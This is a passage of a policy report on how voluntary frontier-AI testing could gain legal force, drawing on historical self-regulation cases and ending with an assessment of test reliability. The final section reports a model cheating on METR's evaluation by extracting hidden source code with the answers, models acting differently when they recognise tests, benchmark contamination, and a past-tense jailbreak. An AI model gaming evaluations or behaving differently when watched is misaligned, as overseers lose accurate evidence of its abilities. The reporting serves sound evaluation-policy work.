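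NERC has moved faster when FERC has set a deadline. On 16 July 2026 FERC ordered it to file standards for data centres and similar users by 31 December, because NERC's voluntary timetable did not offer enough certainty, according to the National Law Review's *FERC Directs NERC To File Reliability Standards That Apply To Data Centers* (2026). By mid-October a draft had passed the final industry ballot. It would apply to computing loads of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026). NERC filed its proposal in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026). NERC already had a plan for large loads before July, so the work took longer than the four months between order and filing. Still, a supervising agency can evidently speed up a private body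 a good deal by naming a problem and setting a date.

### Penalties and results on the grid

NERC can fine a company after giving it notice and a chance to be heard. It must then file the fine with FERC, and the fine can take effect from the 31st day after filing. FERC may review the fine on its own initiative or at the company's request, and may change or cancel it. A review does not suspend the fine unless FERC orders it. *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), put the maximum in August 2026 at $1,584,648 per violation per day, so a ten-day violation could cost almost $16 million. Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout.

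The record since 2007 is encouraging but hard to interpret. Vegetation has still caused outages, but none has cascaded across the grid as in 2003. The worst, in 2007, cut off about 40,000 customers. Florida in 2008 and the Southwest in 2011 did have major blackouts. Both began with human errors and happened partly because operators did not know enough about the state of the system, the same weakness investigators had found in 2003. First and Faugust left open whether the improvement came from the mandatory standards or "sheer luck". Large blackouts are so rare that two decades may not be long enough to tell.

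### Steam boilers

For boilers, by contrast, a state wrote binding rules first, and a private body then produced a common code that other states could adopt.

Steam boilers became more dangerous as factories demanded more power. The typical pressure rose from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). More than 2,000 boilers exploded in the society's first decade, the 1880s. The federal government was reluctant to regulate industry, so it left standards to private groups. At the turn of the century no state had a legal code for boilers, according to ASME.

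On 10 March 1905 an old boiler exploded at the Grover Shoe Factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The explosion collapsed the building and started fires, killing 58 people and injuring 117. In response, Massachusetts appointed a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in 1908, according to ASME's *140 Years and Counting*.

Boiler rules differed from state to state, which was awkward for manufacturers because a boiler built for one state might not be legal in the next. ASME's engineers wrote a common code, and the society published the first edition, dated 1914, in 1915. The code had legal force only in states that adopted it by statute or regulation, which they did one at a time. A state could also amend the code, ignore it, or stay with an older edition.

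Frontier developers may come to want a common code for the same reason, now that California and Illinois have passed separate AI laws. A standards body could offer states a testing protocol even if Congress did nothing. But states that adopted a particular edition would have to act again to adopt each update. If the body revised its tests every quarter, developers could soon face different versions in different states.

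Boilers are also much easier to inspect than AI models. An inspector can measure the thickness of a plate and check for leaks by filling the boiler with water at more than its working pressure. A boiler that passes in one city will behave much the same in another. Engineers also largely agree on what makes a boiler burst, while testers of frontier models have not yet reached that kind of agreement about models.

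It is hard to say how many explosions the code prevented, because over the same decades steelmaking and welding improved, insurers inspected many boilers on their own initiative, and electric motors replaced steam engines in factories.

### Film and video in Britain

The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) comes closest to what Hassabis proposed, because its examiners review each product before release and the company that submits it pays a fee. In 1909, local councils gained the power to license cinemas under a law intended to prevent fires, and some used it to control what cinemas showed. A film could therefore be allowed in one town and banned in the next. The film industry founded the board in 1912, as the British Board of Film Censors, to issue a single national certificate that it hoped councils would trust.

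The Board had no legal power, and no Act of Parliament required films to be certified. But councils made its certificates a condition of cinema licences, so a film without one had few places to play. Councils could overrule the Board, and still can, by allowing a film it has refused or banning one it has passed.

This arrangement did not cover home video, because a shop renting out cassettes did not need a cinema licence. In the early 1980s newspapers campaigned against violent films on cassette, which they called "video nasties". Parliament responded with the Video Recordings Act 1984. According to the barristers at Gough Square Chambers (2015), the Act required distributors to submit all but a few exempt types of video to the BBFC, and made it a crime to supply, or offer to supply, an unclassified video.

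A government minister designates the classifying body and approves its fees. A company can appeal a refusal to a committee that can overturn it. These checks matter because the Act imposes what this report earlier called a duty to pass, so a refusal makes it illegal to supply the video anywhere in the country.

The Board has options between full approval and a ban, however. It gives most works an age category, sometimes after asking for cuts. An AI reviewer could use similar grades, for instance by clearing a model for vetted security firms but not yet for the general public. Reviewers might then be more willing to act on a worrying result, because they could do so without keeping the model from everyone.

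The comparison is weaker for the examination itself. A film is finished when the distributor submits it, and the examiners can watch every minute. They may disagree about whether a scene is too violent for a 15-year-old, but they have all seen it. A model's answers depend on the requests it receives, and testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible requests.

Since 1983, a European directive had required member states to notify the European Commission of draft technical regulations before passing them. In 2009 officials discovered that the British government had not done this for the Video Recordings Act 1984. Prosecutors had used the Act's provisions successfully for more than twenty years, but the official notes to the *Video Recordings Act 2010* (2010) explained that the failure to notify made them unenforceable against individuals.

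The government announced the problem in August. A culture minister told the Director of Public Prosecutions to drop all current cases and start no new ones, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Appeal court rejects application to quash convictions*. Officials notified the Commission on 10 September, and the three-month waiting period ended on 11 December, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Parliament then repealed the provisions and immediately revived them in an Act that took effect in January 2010. For about five months, the BBFC could still classify videos, but prosecutors could not charge anyone who ignored its classifications.

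The discovery did not help people already convicted. In 2010 the Court of Appeal refused to quash their convictions, and the Lord Chief Justice called it a "startling proposition" that an Act could be unenforceable for lack of notification, as Solicitors Journal's *Lord Judge rejects "startling" EU rights compliance claim* reported.

The mistake had nothing to do with how well the Board judged videos. Nobody acted on it for 25 years, and most of the people charged under the Act had neither the money nor the reason to examine how Parliament had passed it. AI developers would probably find such a flaw much sooner, because a developer whose model failed its test could have billions of dollars at stake.

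The Act has also become less useful as people have changed how they watch films. It applies to discs and other physical media, so it leaves out most of what people now stream at home. Streaming services that use BBFC ratings generally do so by choice. A law on AI testing that applied to only one way of supplying a model could become outdated just as quickly.

### American hospitals

Hospital accreditation gained legal recognition without a disaster prompting it. Medical and hospital associations founded what is now the Joint Commission in 1951 to inspect hospitals that volunteered. In 1965 Congress created Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, and accepted Joint Commission accreditation as one way for hospitals to qualify for payment. A hospital could instead ask state inspectors to check it against the federal conditions.

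Accreditation therefore remains voluntary, although few hospitals could easily do without Medicare patients. Like brokers after 1964, hospitals can choose between a private regulator and the government. The federal agency that runs Medicare decides which accrediting bodies to recognise, and it can send state inspectors to check the hospitals those bodies have approved.

Because hospitals can choose between private and state inspectors, researchers can compare the two groups. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa, Feyman and colleagues, 2018), published in the medical journal BMJ, covered about 4.2 million patients at 3,337 accredited hospitals and 1,063 that used state inspection between 2014 and 2017. The patients were over 65 and covered by Medicare, according to Crist of Reuters Health.

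The accredited hospitals did not have significantly lower death rates. *Patient Outcomes No Better For Joint Commission–Accredited Hospitals Than Peers* (Commins, 2018) reported that, for 15 common conditions, slightly fewer of their patients returned to hospital within 30 days. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those accredited by its less well-known competitors.

Accredited hospitals tend to be larger and richer, so one might have expected them to do better anyway. Advisory Board (2018) quotes Ashish Jha, one of the researchers, as saying that the result "really makes you worry", given how much faith and money had gone into accreditation. But the study compared private inspection with government inspection, since government inspectors checked the hospitals without accreditation. It cannot show whether either kind makes patients safer than no inspection.

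Supporters of accreditation point to the rest of the research. Pellegrini (2019), in a column for the American College of Surgeons, counted 170 published articles with a statistical analysis of accreditation or certification. He classed 135 as positive, 22 as neutral, 9 as mixed and 4 as negative. This count gives a small study the same weight as one with four million patients, and journals may be more likely to publish positive results. Pellegrini also argued, fairly, that researchers should measure the outcomes that accreditation is designed to improve.

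A later review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, found 24 studies of how patients fared. Fifteen reported benefits, five found none, and no study concluded that accreditation had done harm overall. But some of the favourable studies compared hospitals that followed accreditation standards closely with those that followed them poorly. A well-run hospital will probably both follow the standards better and have fewer deaths, so these comparisons do not show that accreditation itself reduced deaths.

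These studies suggest that accreditation may help, but they give little reason to expect private inspectors to protect patients better than government inspectors do. AI developers could likewise improve their results on a standards body's tests without making their models less harmful, so the body would also need to track what happens after release.

### The four cases compared

| Field | Time before legal force | Trigger | Legal instrument | Who can overrule the private body |
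|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 39 years, from 1968 to 2007 | The 2003 blackout | Energy Policy Act of 2005 | FERC |
| Boilers | Massachusetts issued binding rules 3 years after the explosion; ASME's code came out 10 years after it | The 1905 Brockton explosion | State laws and regulations adopting ASME's code | Each state |
| Film and video | 72 years, from 1912 to 1984 | The press campaign against "video nasties" | Video Recordings Act 1984, revived in 2010 | Councils for cinema; an appeals committee for video |
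| Hospitals | 14 years, from 1951 to 1965 | The creation of Medicare | The 1965 Medicare law | The federal Medicare agency |

Electricity and boilers fit the common pattern of a disaster followed by a statute, but total harm does not explain the timing well. More than 2,000 boilers exploded in a decade without leading to a state code. A single explosion that killed 58 people in one building then led to one.

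Preparation before a disaster also matters. Congress could use a text the electricity industry had already agreed on, while Massachusetts had to appoint a board and wait three years for its rules. Anyone who wants a particular system of AI testing should therefore draft the bill before a serious accident. Afterward, legislators will be in a hurry and may take whatever text is available, including one written mainly by the companies it would govern.

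In all four cases the voluntary body gained legal force, so they cannot show how often this happens or that a disaster is necessary. They leave out bodies that tried to gain legal force and failed, and those that worked well enough without it. The waiting times also depend on the starting date. The British film industry had its own censor for 72 years before the 1984 Act, but home video had been common for only a few years.

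The four cases also cannot show that legal force made people safer. The grid's record might be partly due to luck, and the hospital studies mostly compare one kind of inspection with another, or better hospitals with worse ones.

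## Voluntary schemes that stayed voluntary or were replaced

Many voluntary schemes never gain legal force. Some have lasted for decades because of habit and commercial pressure. Congress replaced one with a new overseer after a scandal.

### Genetically modified foods

In a 1992 policy, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates most American food, invited developers of genetically modified plants to consult it before selling food made from them. In this voluntary process, the developer assesses the food's safety and sends the FDA a summary. Officials look for unresolved problems, such as a new toxin or allergen, and ask for more information if they need it. According to the FDA's *Programs on Food from New Plant Varieties*, the agency ends the process by writing to the developer that it has no questions about the assessment and that the developer remains legally responsible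 for the food.

In January 2001, FDA tried to make part of this voluntary process compulsory with a proposed rule, *Premarket Notice Concerning Bioengineered Foods* (2001). The rule would have required developers to notify the agency at least 120 days before marketing a bioengineered food and to provide information showing that it was as safe as its conventional counterpart (FDA, 2001). The change looked easy because FDA believed that every such food then on the market had already been through the voluntary process.

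FDA never finalized the rule. GAO's *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2008) reported that many of the people its auditors interviewed supported it, including a representative of the grocery manufacturers. But FDA officials told GAO that the rule might no longer be needed, because voluntary consultation was working well and fully protected public health. The agency had completed 184 consultations by April 2019, according to Daily Intake's *FDA Encourages Participation in Voluntary Plant Biotechnology Consultation Program* (2019), and the process is still voluntary.

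The Hassabis plan would make testing compulsory once the tests had proved "effective and robust", but FDA's officials treated the success of a voluntary process as a reason to leave it voluntary. AI developers could make the same argument in 2028, with some justification, if every frontier model had been tested and nothing had gone badly wrong. But the developer most likely to cause trouble might be one that didn't exist yet, or one that later stopped cooperating.

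Critics objected more to the quality of the consultations than to gaps in participation. The consumer group CSPI examined 14 of the 53 data summaries that FDA had reviewed and judged the companies' data inadequate to ensure safety, although it said the crops then on sale appeared safe to eat. GAO's earlier report, *Genetically Modified Foods*, found that experts considered the tests themselves adequate, but advised FDA to verify companies' raw data at random. Participation may also have been incomplete, since CSPI reported in *Rule on genetically engineered food stalled at FDA* that Monsanto might inadvertently have marketed a modified canola without consulting the agency.

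A consultation before sale also misses products that escape earlier. In August 2006 the Department of Agriculture announced that traces of a regulated genetically modified rice had been found in ordinary rice supplies, and several countries refused American rice. GAO found no evidence that the rice had harmed anyone's health, but a rice industry representative said compulsory notification would have reduced the financial damage. FDA had just created a separate voluntary review for plants still in field trials. An AI scheme that covered only public release would likewise miss models that escaped before release.

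### Food ingredients

FDA has recently taken the opposite course with food ingredients. Federal law exempts an ingredient from approval as a food additive if qualified experts generally recognise it as safe (GRAS), and a company may decide for itself that its ingredient qualifies. FDA proposed a voluntary procedure for reporting such decisions in 1997 and made it final in 2016. By March 2025 the agency had filed more than 1,200 notices from companies, according to Holland & Knight's *From Voluntary To Mandatory* (2026). Yet by 2011 at least 1,000 substances had entered the market without a notice.

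Many companies had not been submitting the notices, and in August 2026 FDA proposed to make them mandatory. It left consultation voluntary, and nearly everyone took part in that scheme. In both cases FDA seems to have responded more to how many companies took part than to evidence that its review was good. Two cases can't establish a rule, though, and politics also played a part, because Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had made food ingredients a priority.

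The proposed duty is weaker than the duty to submit before release described earlier for AI. A company could sell an ingredient before filing its notice and while FDA reviewed it, and would not have to send FDA the underlying safety data. Mondaq's *FDA's Proposed GRAS Rule* (2026) explained that a company that never notified FDA could still sell the ingredient but might face closer scrutiny.

The proposal is mild partly because FDA may lack the power to do more. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Self-GRAS No More?* (2026) reports that the agency acknowledged in 2016 that Congress had not expressly authorized it to require the notices, and predicts a serious legal challenge. FDA's acting commissioner has said that requiring full approval before sale would take an act of Congress. Comments on the proposal close on 9 December 2026. If FDA adopts the rule, it would take effect 60 days after publication,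 and companies would then have 18 months to comply, according to National Law Review's *FDA's Proposed GRAS Rule* (2026).

Covington's *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* (2026) noted that the proposal would also exempt substances that have been through the consultation on modified foods. A developer of modified food that relied on the GRAS exemption would apparently have to either consult FDA or file a notice, which is fairly close to what FDA proposed in 2001.

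### Schemes that work without legal power

American film and video game ratings have stayed private, partly because of the First Amendment. Most cinemas enforce film ratings, and console makers and large retailers generally will not carry a game without a rating. A studio or publisher can legally refuse a rating, but it will lose much of its market.

The American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, to inspect power plants and grade how well they are run. INPO can't close a plant or fine its owner, but the industry's mutual insurer considers its grades when setting premiums, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut a plant down. King and Lenox reported in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that by 2000 INPO had twice chosen to give the Commission its own assessment of a plant, and that the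 Commission ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

The political scientist Joseph Rees studied INPO and judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. Drawing on his work, King and Lenox attributed this success to the industry's small number of companies, regulation that limited competition between them, and the threat of action by the Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Frontier AI also has few companies, but they compete fiercely, and the federal testing centre has no power to act on a bad result.

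### How auditors lost their own scheme

Before 2002, an American accounting firm that audited listed companies had another firm review its quality controls, usually every three years, under a programme run by the profession's institute. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron, which went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts. Within weeks of the bankruptcy, Deloitte & Touche, another of the largest firms, completed a review of Andersen and gave it a clean report.

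In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board under the SEC. Firms that audit companies with publicly traded shares must register with the Board, and its own staff inspect them. Only two of the Board's five members may be accountants. Congress could instead have made peer review compulsory and supervised it more closely, much as it had strengthened brokers' self-regulation over the years.

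The power companies kept their self-regulator after the 2003 blackout, though their voluntary standards had also failed to prevent a disaster. They had spent years asking Congress to make those standards binding, and nobody could say that they had just vouched for one another. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic chose the assessors for the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and a model it had cleared then did serious harm, the Authority would be in a position more like the auditors'. Companies that want it to survive a scandal have a self-interested reason to accept independent testers now.

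### What companies do when nobody can punish them

King and Lenox made one of the most careful studies of a voluntary scheme without penalties, the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. The Chemical Manufacturers Association created it in 1989, after the industry's reputation had fallen sharply. The most damaging event was an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent.

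Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care, which had six codes covering more than 100 management practices. The codes required practices, not specific results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could in theory have complied by using less office paper. Members graded their own progress each year. When King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for failing to follow the codes.

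The researchers used the toxic emissions that factories must report to the government. Their data covered 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Because some chemicals are far worse than others, they weighted each by the size of spill that requires an emergency response. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated the emissions to be expected from a factory of a given size in a given branch of the industry:

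*relative emissions = actual weighted emissions − expected weighted emissions*

A positive figure meant a factory was dirtier than its peers. King and Lenox put the figures on a common scale, averaged them for each company, and compared how fast members and non-members improved.

Companies were more likely to belong to Responsible Care if they were dirtier, larger or better known. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but the improvement sped up after 1990 only among non-members. King and Lenox suggested that Responsible Care might have drawn campaigners' and regulators' attention towards non-members.

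The study found no sign that members cleaned up faster than non-members, but it does not establish that membership made companies worse. When the researchers compared each company only with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, though few companies joined or left, so this comparison rested on limited data. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. The study did not measure accidents.

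Responsible Care later improved. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry answered the criticism by pointing to a new management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report had credited the research with directly helping the programme fulfil its promise. So embarrassment can improve a voluntary scheme, but here it depended on emissions data that the law required companies to report. Outsiders have no comparable public record for AI models.

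The closest thing to such a study in AI is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, in which Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 leading companies on their eight 2023 commitments to the White House. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find faults, and looked for evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

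The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

The scores reflect disclosure as much as conduct. A company that guarded its weights well and sensibly kept the details secret would have scored zero, and some signatories hardly develop models. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, each scored at least 60 per cent, so the companies that matter most for frontier testing did better than average. But nobody had arranged to monitor the commitments, and two years later outsiders still couldn't tell which ones the companies had kept. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments state what evidence would show compliance, fit the kind of company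 making them, and require a public progress report, for instance after six months.

A company can also withdraw a voluntary promise. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it intends to apply as its models become more capable. It dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The change is understandable, because a company that paused alone might hand the lead to a less careful rival. The same concern supports a legal duty that applies to every developer at once.

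### Whether voluntary schemes lead to law or prevent it

Supporters of starting with a voluntary scheme say it prepares the ground for law. In the Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026), Mingyan Liu argued that officials and companies can quickly write soft law (codes and frameworks that nobody can enforce in court), and that companies that help write the rules have less reason to fight them. Testers also learn what works while mistakes still do little harm. The electricity industry's history supports this view, since its standards and its draft law were ready when Congress finally acted.

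Opponents reply that a voluntary scheme takes away the pressure that would have produced a law. According to King and Lenox, the chemical manufacturers' association originally existed to protect its members from harmful regulation. The trade journalist Nick Basta reported that some people saw Responsible Care as a move to head off "an avalanche of regulation", though he thought its later compulsory audits remarkable. Wang and colleagues warned that a public promise can make a company look responsible when it has changed nothing. Hatheway (2026) argued in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that reviewing a model is not meaningful oversight if the review has no consequences.

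Economists such as Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell call this pre-emption, a usage unrelated to federal law overriding state law. Suppose that a law would prevent $100 million of harm to the public, but campaigning for it would cost $30 million in time and money. The campaign is worth running because the public would gain $70 million overall. If the companies voluntarily prevent $75 million of the harm, the law would prevent only another $25 million, which is less than the campaign would cost, so the campaigners stop.

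In this example the public does slightly better without the law, since it gets $75 million of protection and spends nothing on a campaign. Pre-emption can therefore be good for everyone if the protection is real and lasts. If people believe that the companies have prevented $75 million of harm when they have prevented only $20 million, they still don't campaign, and they lose $50 million compared with having the law. So independent checks matter even to someone who would be happy for testing to stay voluntary.

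The companies also have trouble keeping their commitments. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, pointed out that the whole industry suffers when self-regulation fails, so each company is tempted to let the others do the work. A credible threat of regulation counters this temptation, and King listed such threats and outside pressure groups among the things that discipline members of effective programmes. But a scheme that satisfies the public also makes the threat less credible.

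Neither side explains very well why FDA's 2001 proposal on genetically modified foods never became a rule. Important parts of the industry wanted the rule, so the companies' voluntary efforts did not stall it by placating the regulator. FDA's years of experience with the voluntary process did not produce a rule either. The agency had no deadline for deciding, and it had more urgent things to do.

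Liu's essay takes a middle position that fits this evidence. She asked whether Executive Order 14409, the voluntary federal review of frontier models, would be a first layer of law or whether the administration meant to leave it in place indefinitely. She warned of "a decade of voluntary commitments and no enforceable accountability". Voluntary testing probably gives lawmakers better tests and people who know how to run them, but no reason to act, so the law that sets up the voluntary stage should also provide for its end.

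### Four ways to stop a scheme from stalling

The simplest option is to set a fixed conversion date in statute. Starting on 1 January 2029, for example, no developer could release a frontier model in the United States unless the model had passed the tests. The scheme would then become binding unless those who want to keep it voluntary won a vote in Congress, whereas at present it stays voluntary if Congress does nothing.

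One risk is that the tests won't be ready in time. Congress could reduce it by setting separate dates for submitting models and passing the tests. Developers might have to submit their models from 2028, which requires testers but no agreed pass mark, and to pass from 2029 unless the supervising agency published reasons for a delay. The statute should limit these delays, perhaps to a single one-year extension, so that the agency can't keep postponing the deadline.

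A trigger event is a specified event that makes the duty begin. In Hassabis's plan, the trigger is proof that testing works. The FDA's experience suggests adding a trigger for failure, such as a developer releasing a frontier model without submitting it for testing. A percentage would be a poor trigger in such a small industry. If developers released 20 frontier models a year and the law allowed 10 per cent to go untested, two models could go untested every year without triggering the duty, and those might be the two that most needed testing.

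Using a serious accident as the trigger would mean acting too late for the people hurt in it, though the option is tempting because an accident would settle the political argument. Congress also shouldn't let the standards body decide whether any trigger has occurred, because its members would be deciding whether they should be regulated.

A backstop agency is a public body that can step in if a private body fails. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is the backstop for INPO, and the SEC was the backstop for brokers who stayed outside their association. If Congress gave the federal testing centre similar powers over AI developers, the centre could also step in when the standards body missed a deadline. It would need its staff and secure computers in place beforehand, because developers will not fear an agency that is unable to step in.

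A legislature can also write the backstop into the law itself, so that it takes effect without an agency writing a rule. In the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984, Congress set deadlines for the Environmental Protection Agency to write treatment standards for hazardous waste. If the agency missed the last deadline, the law would ban companies from putting that waste in the ground at all. This gave companies that might have benefited from a delay a reason to want the standards finished. Such a harsh default would be riskier for AI, since it could keep a harmless model off the market only because officials were slow.

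A sunset clause makes the voluntary arrangement expire. For example, Congress might give a standards body official recognition and some protection from antitrust suits, but only for three years. To keep these benefits, the companies would have to ask Congress to renew the arrangement, and Congress could then insist on a binding duty. The 2023 White House commitments had no such deadline. They were to last until regulations covering the same issues came into force, so the companies could wait indefinitely. But if the companies don't much value the benefits they would lose, a sunset clause may leave the country with neither a voluntary scheme nor a law, so it needs a backstop agency.

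All four devices face two good objections. First, companies may refuse to join a voluntary scheme that will later bind them, or may help the testers less if every improvement in the tests brings the duty closer. This is another reason to prefer a fixed date to a trigger that depends on the tests succeeding. Second, a Congress willing to pass any of these clauses could pass the duty itself, and a later Congress could repeal either. The clauses are worth having mainly when there are enough votes for a binding duty now but the tests are not ready, because those votes may be gone by the time the tests are ready.

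## Deciding when a test is reliable enough to block a release

Hassabis would make passing compulsory once the testing protocol had proved "effective and robust", but he did not define either term. Somebody will have to define them before a test can keep a product off the market, because a developer that loses months of sales will want to know why it should trust the result.

In ordinary use, an effective test catches most dangerous models without stopping many safe ones. A robust test gives the same answer when another team runs it, when developers have prepared for it, and when models improve. A supervising agency could check six things:

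- Validity: the test measures the danger it claims to measure.
- Reproducibility: different teams testing the same model get the same result.
- Full elicitation: testers draw out everything the model can do, and not only what it does at the first attempt.
- Secrecy: developers have not seen the tasks.
- Stated uncertainty: each result comes with its margin of error.
- Discrimination: the test still separates more dangerous models from less dangerous ones as models improve.

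Studies from 2025 and 2026 found problems with all six.

### Whether the test measures the danger

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in pre-release tests and how they behave in real use. Many benchmarks let a model reach the right answer by a shortcut, especially in multiple-choice questions. Benchmarks can also miss harmful errors. When researchers trained models to sound warm, the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about the same on benchmarks as more reliable models. Testers also cannot anticipate everything users will try, and users have got round safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

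*Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles about benchmarks and offered a checklist for improving their construct validity, meaning that a high score reflects the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Validity is especially hard to achieve in tests for weapons risks, because a model might score highly on a biology exam without being able to guide a novice through the laboratory work. The most direct check is to give people a difficult task and measure how much the model helps them, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) noted that tests with representative numbers of human participants are uncommon.

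Cyber tests come closer to the real danger because testers can build a practice network for the model to attack. After Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on one such network, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended business systems once it had access to them. AISI also noted that its practice networks are easier targets than real ones because they lack some of the defences. This is a sensible way to report a test because it limits the conclusion to what the model did.

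### When the answer depends on the tester

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tried in June to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon of ten hours means a model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person ten hours. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

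METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted them as failures, which is its usual practice, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The margins of error were also wide, at 5 to 40 hours for the lowest estimate and 13 to 11,400 hours for the middle one. If the law had barred models with a time horizon above 48 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed under METR's usual scoring rule and failed under either of the others.

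METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still used other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, along with the long-term trend, to conclude that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. So experts can reach a reasonable judgment without a reliable score, but a regulator would find that judgment harder to defend against a developer who disagreed.

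*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that the format of a test can also change measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. Results also vary by chance between runs. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) gave each prompt to a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, 20 times and treated the majority verdict as correct. A single run matched that verdict 92.5 per cent of the time, and using three runs raised this to 95 per cent.

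Human graders may disagree even more. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a study in which three psychiatrists rated the safety of models' answers on mental health. Their agreement ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, where 1 is perfect. The paper proposes minimum reliability scores, but warns that meeting them could become a formality.

Testers can fix much of this by repeating their runs, settling the scoring rule in advance and recording the details that another team would need to repeat the test. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), these include the version of the system, the test environment and the criteria for success. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reproduced the scores that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4 on a coding benchmark. But OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of that benchmark's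 tasks are broken, so two teams can agree on a score that is still a poor measure of a model's coding ability.

### Drawing out a model's full ability

A test can clear a dangerous model because the testers stopped too early. Models work through long tasks by generating text, which testers count in tokens (words or pieces of words), and every token costs money. One of AISI's practice networks would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete, and AISI found that no model could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens. For its shorter cyber tasks, AISI has capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, a twelfth of that amount, to keep results comparable.

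Testers cannot find the limit of what a model can do by raising the token budget. Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released over 18 months and found that each doubling of the budget improved performance by roughly the same amount, with no sign of levelling off. A binding rule would therefore have to name a budget, perhaps what a well-funded criminal group could spend, and raise it as computing becomes cheaper.

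Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, which can make a result misleading however much the testers spend.

Testers can check their skill with a positive control, a model already known to have the dangerous ability. If they cannot find the ability there, their failure to find it in a new model is little evidence that the new model lacks it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, observed that AI laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often testers succeed against them.

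### Secret tasks and worn-out tests

OpenAI's experience with coding benchmarks shows how a respected test can become unreliable. In 2024 it had three experts review each of 1,699 programming problems and kept the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark, before counting any flaws in the rest. Every frontier model OpenAI checked could also recite the official solution or details of the question for some tasks, so all of them had seen part of the benchmark in training.

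OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which frontier models' scores rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. It withdrew that recommendation too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after finding that some of the tasks were broken. The number of broken tasks was uncertain. Software agents working with a researcher put the share at 27.4 per cent and human engineers put it at 34.1 per cent, while an independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, classed 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks as unsolvable. Some models had also copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

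Developers want high scores on these coding benchmarks, but in a test for danger they want their models to look harmless, so the same flaws would cause different problems. A task that rejected correct answers would make a dangerous model look less capable and help it pass. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model to refuse those requests while still answering similar ones.

Hassabis expected the standards body to have its own held-out tests eventually, but not at first. Passing should not be required until it has them, however good the earlier tests look.

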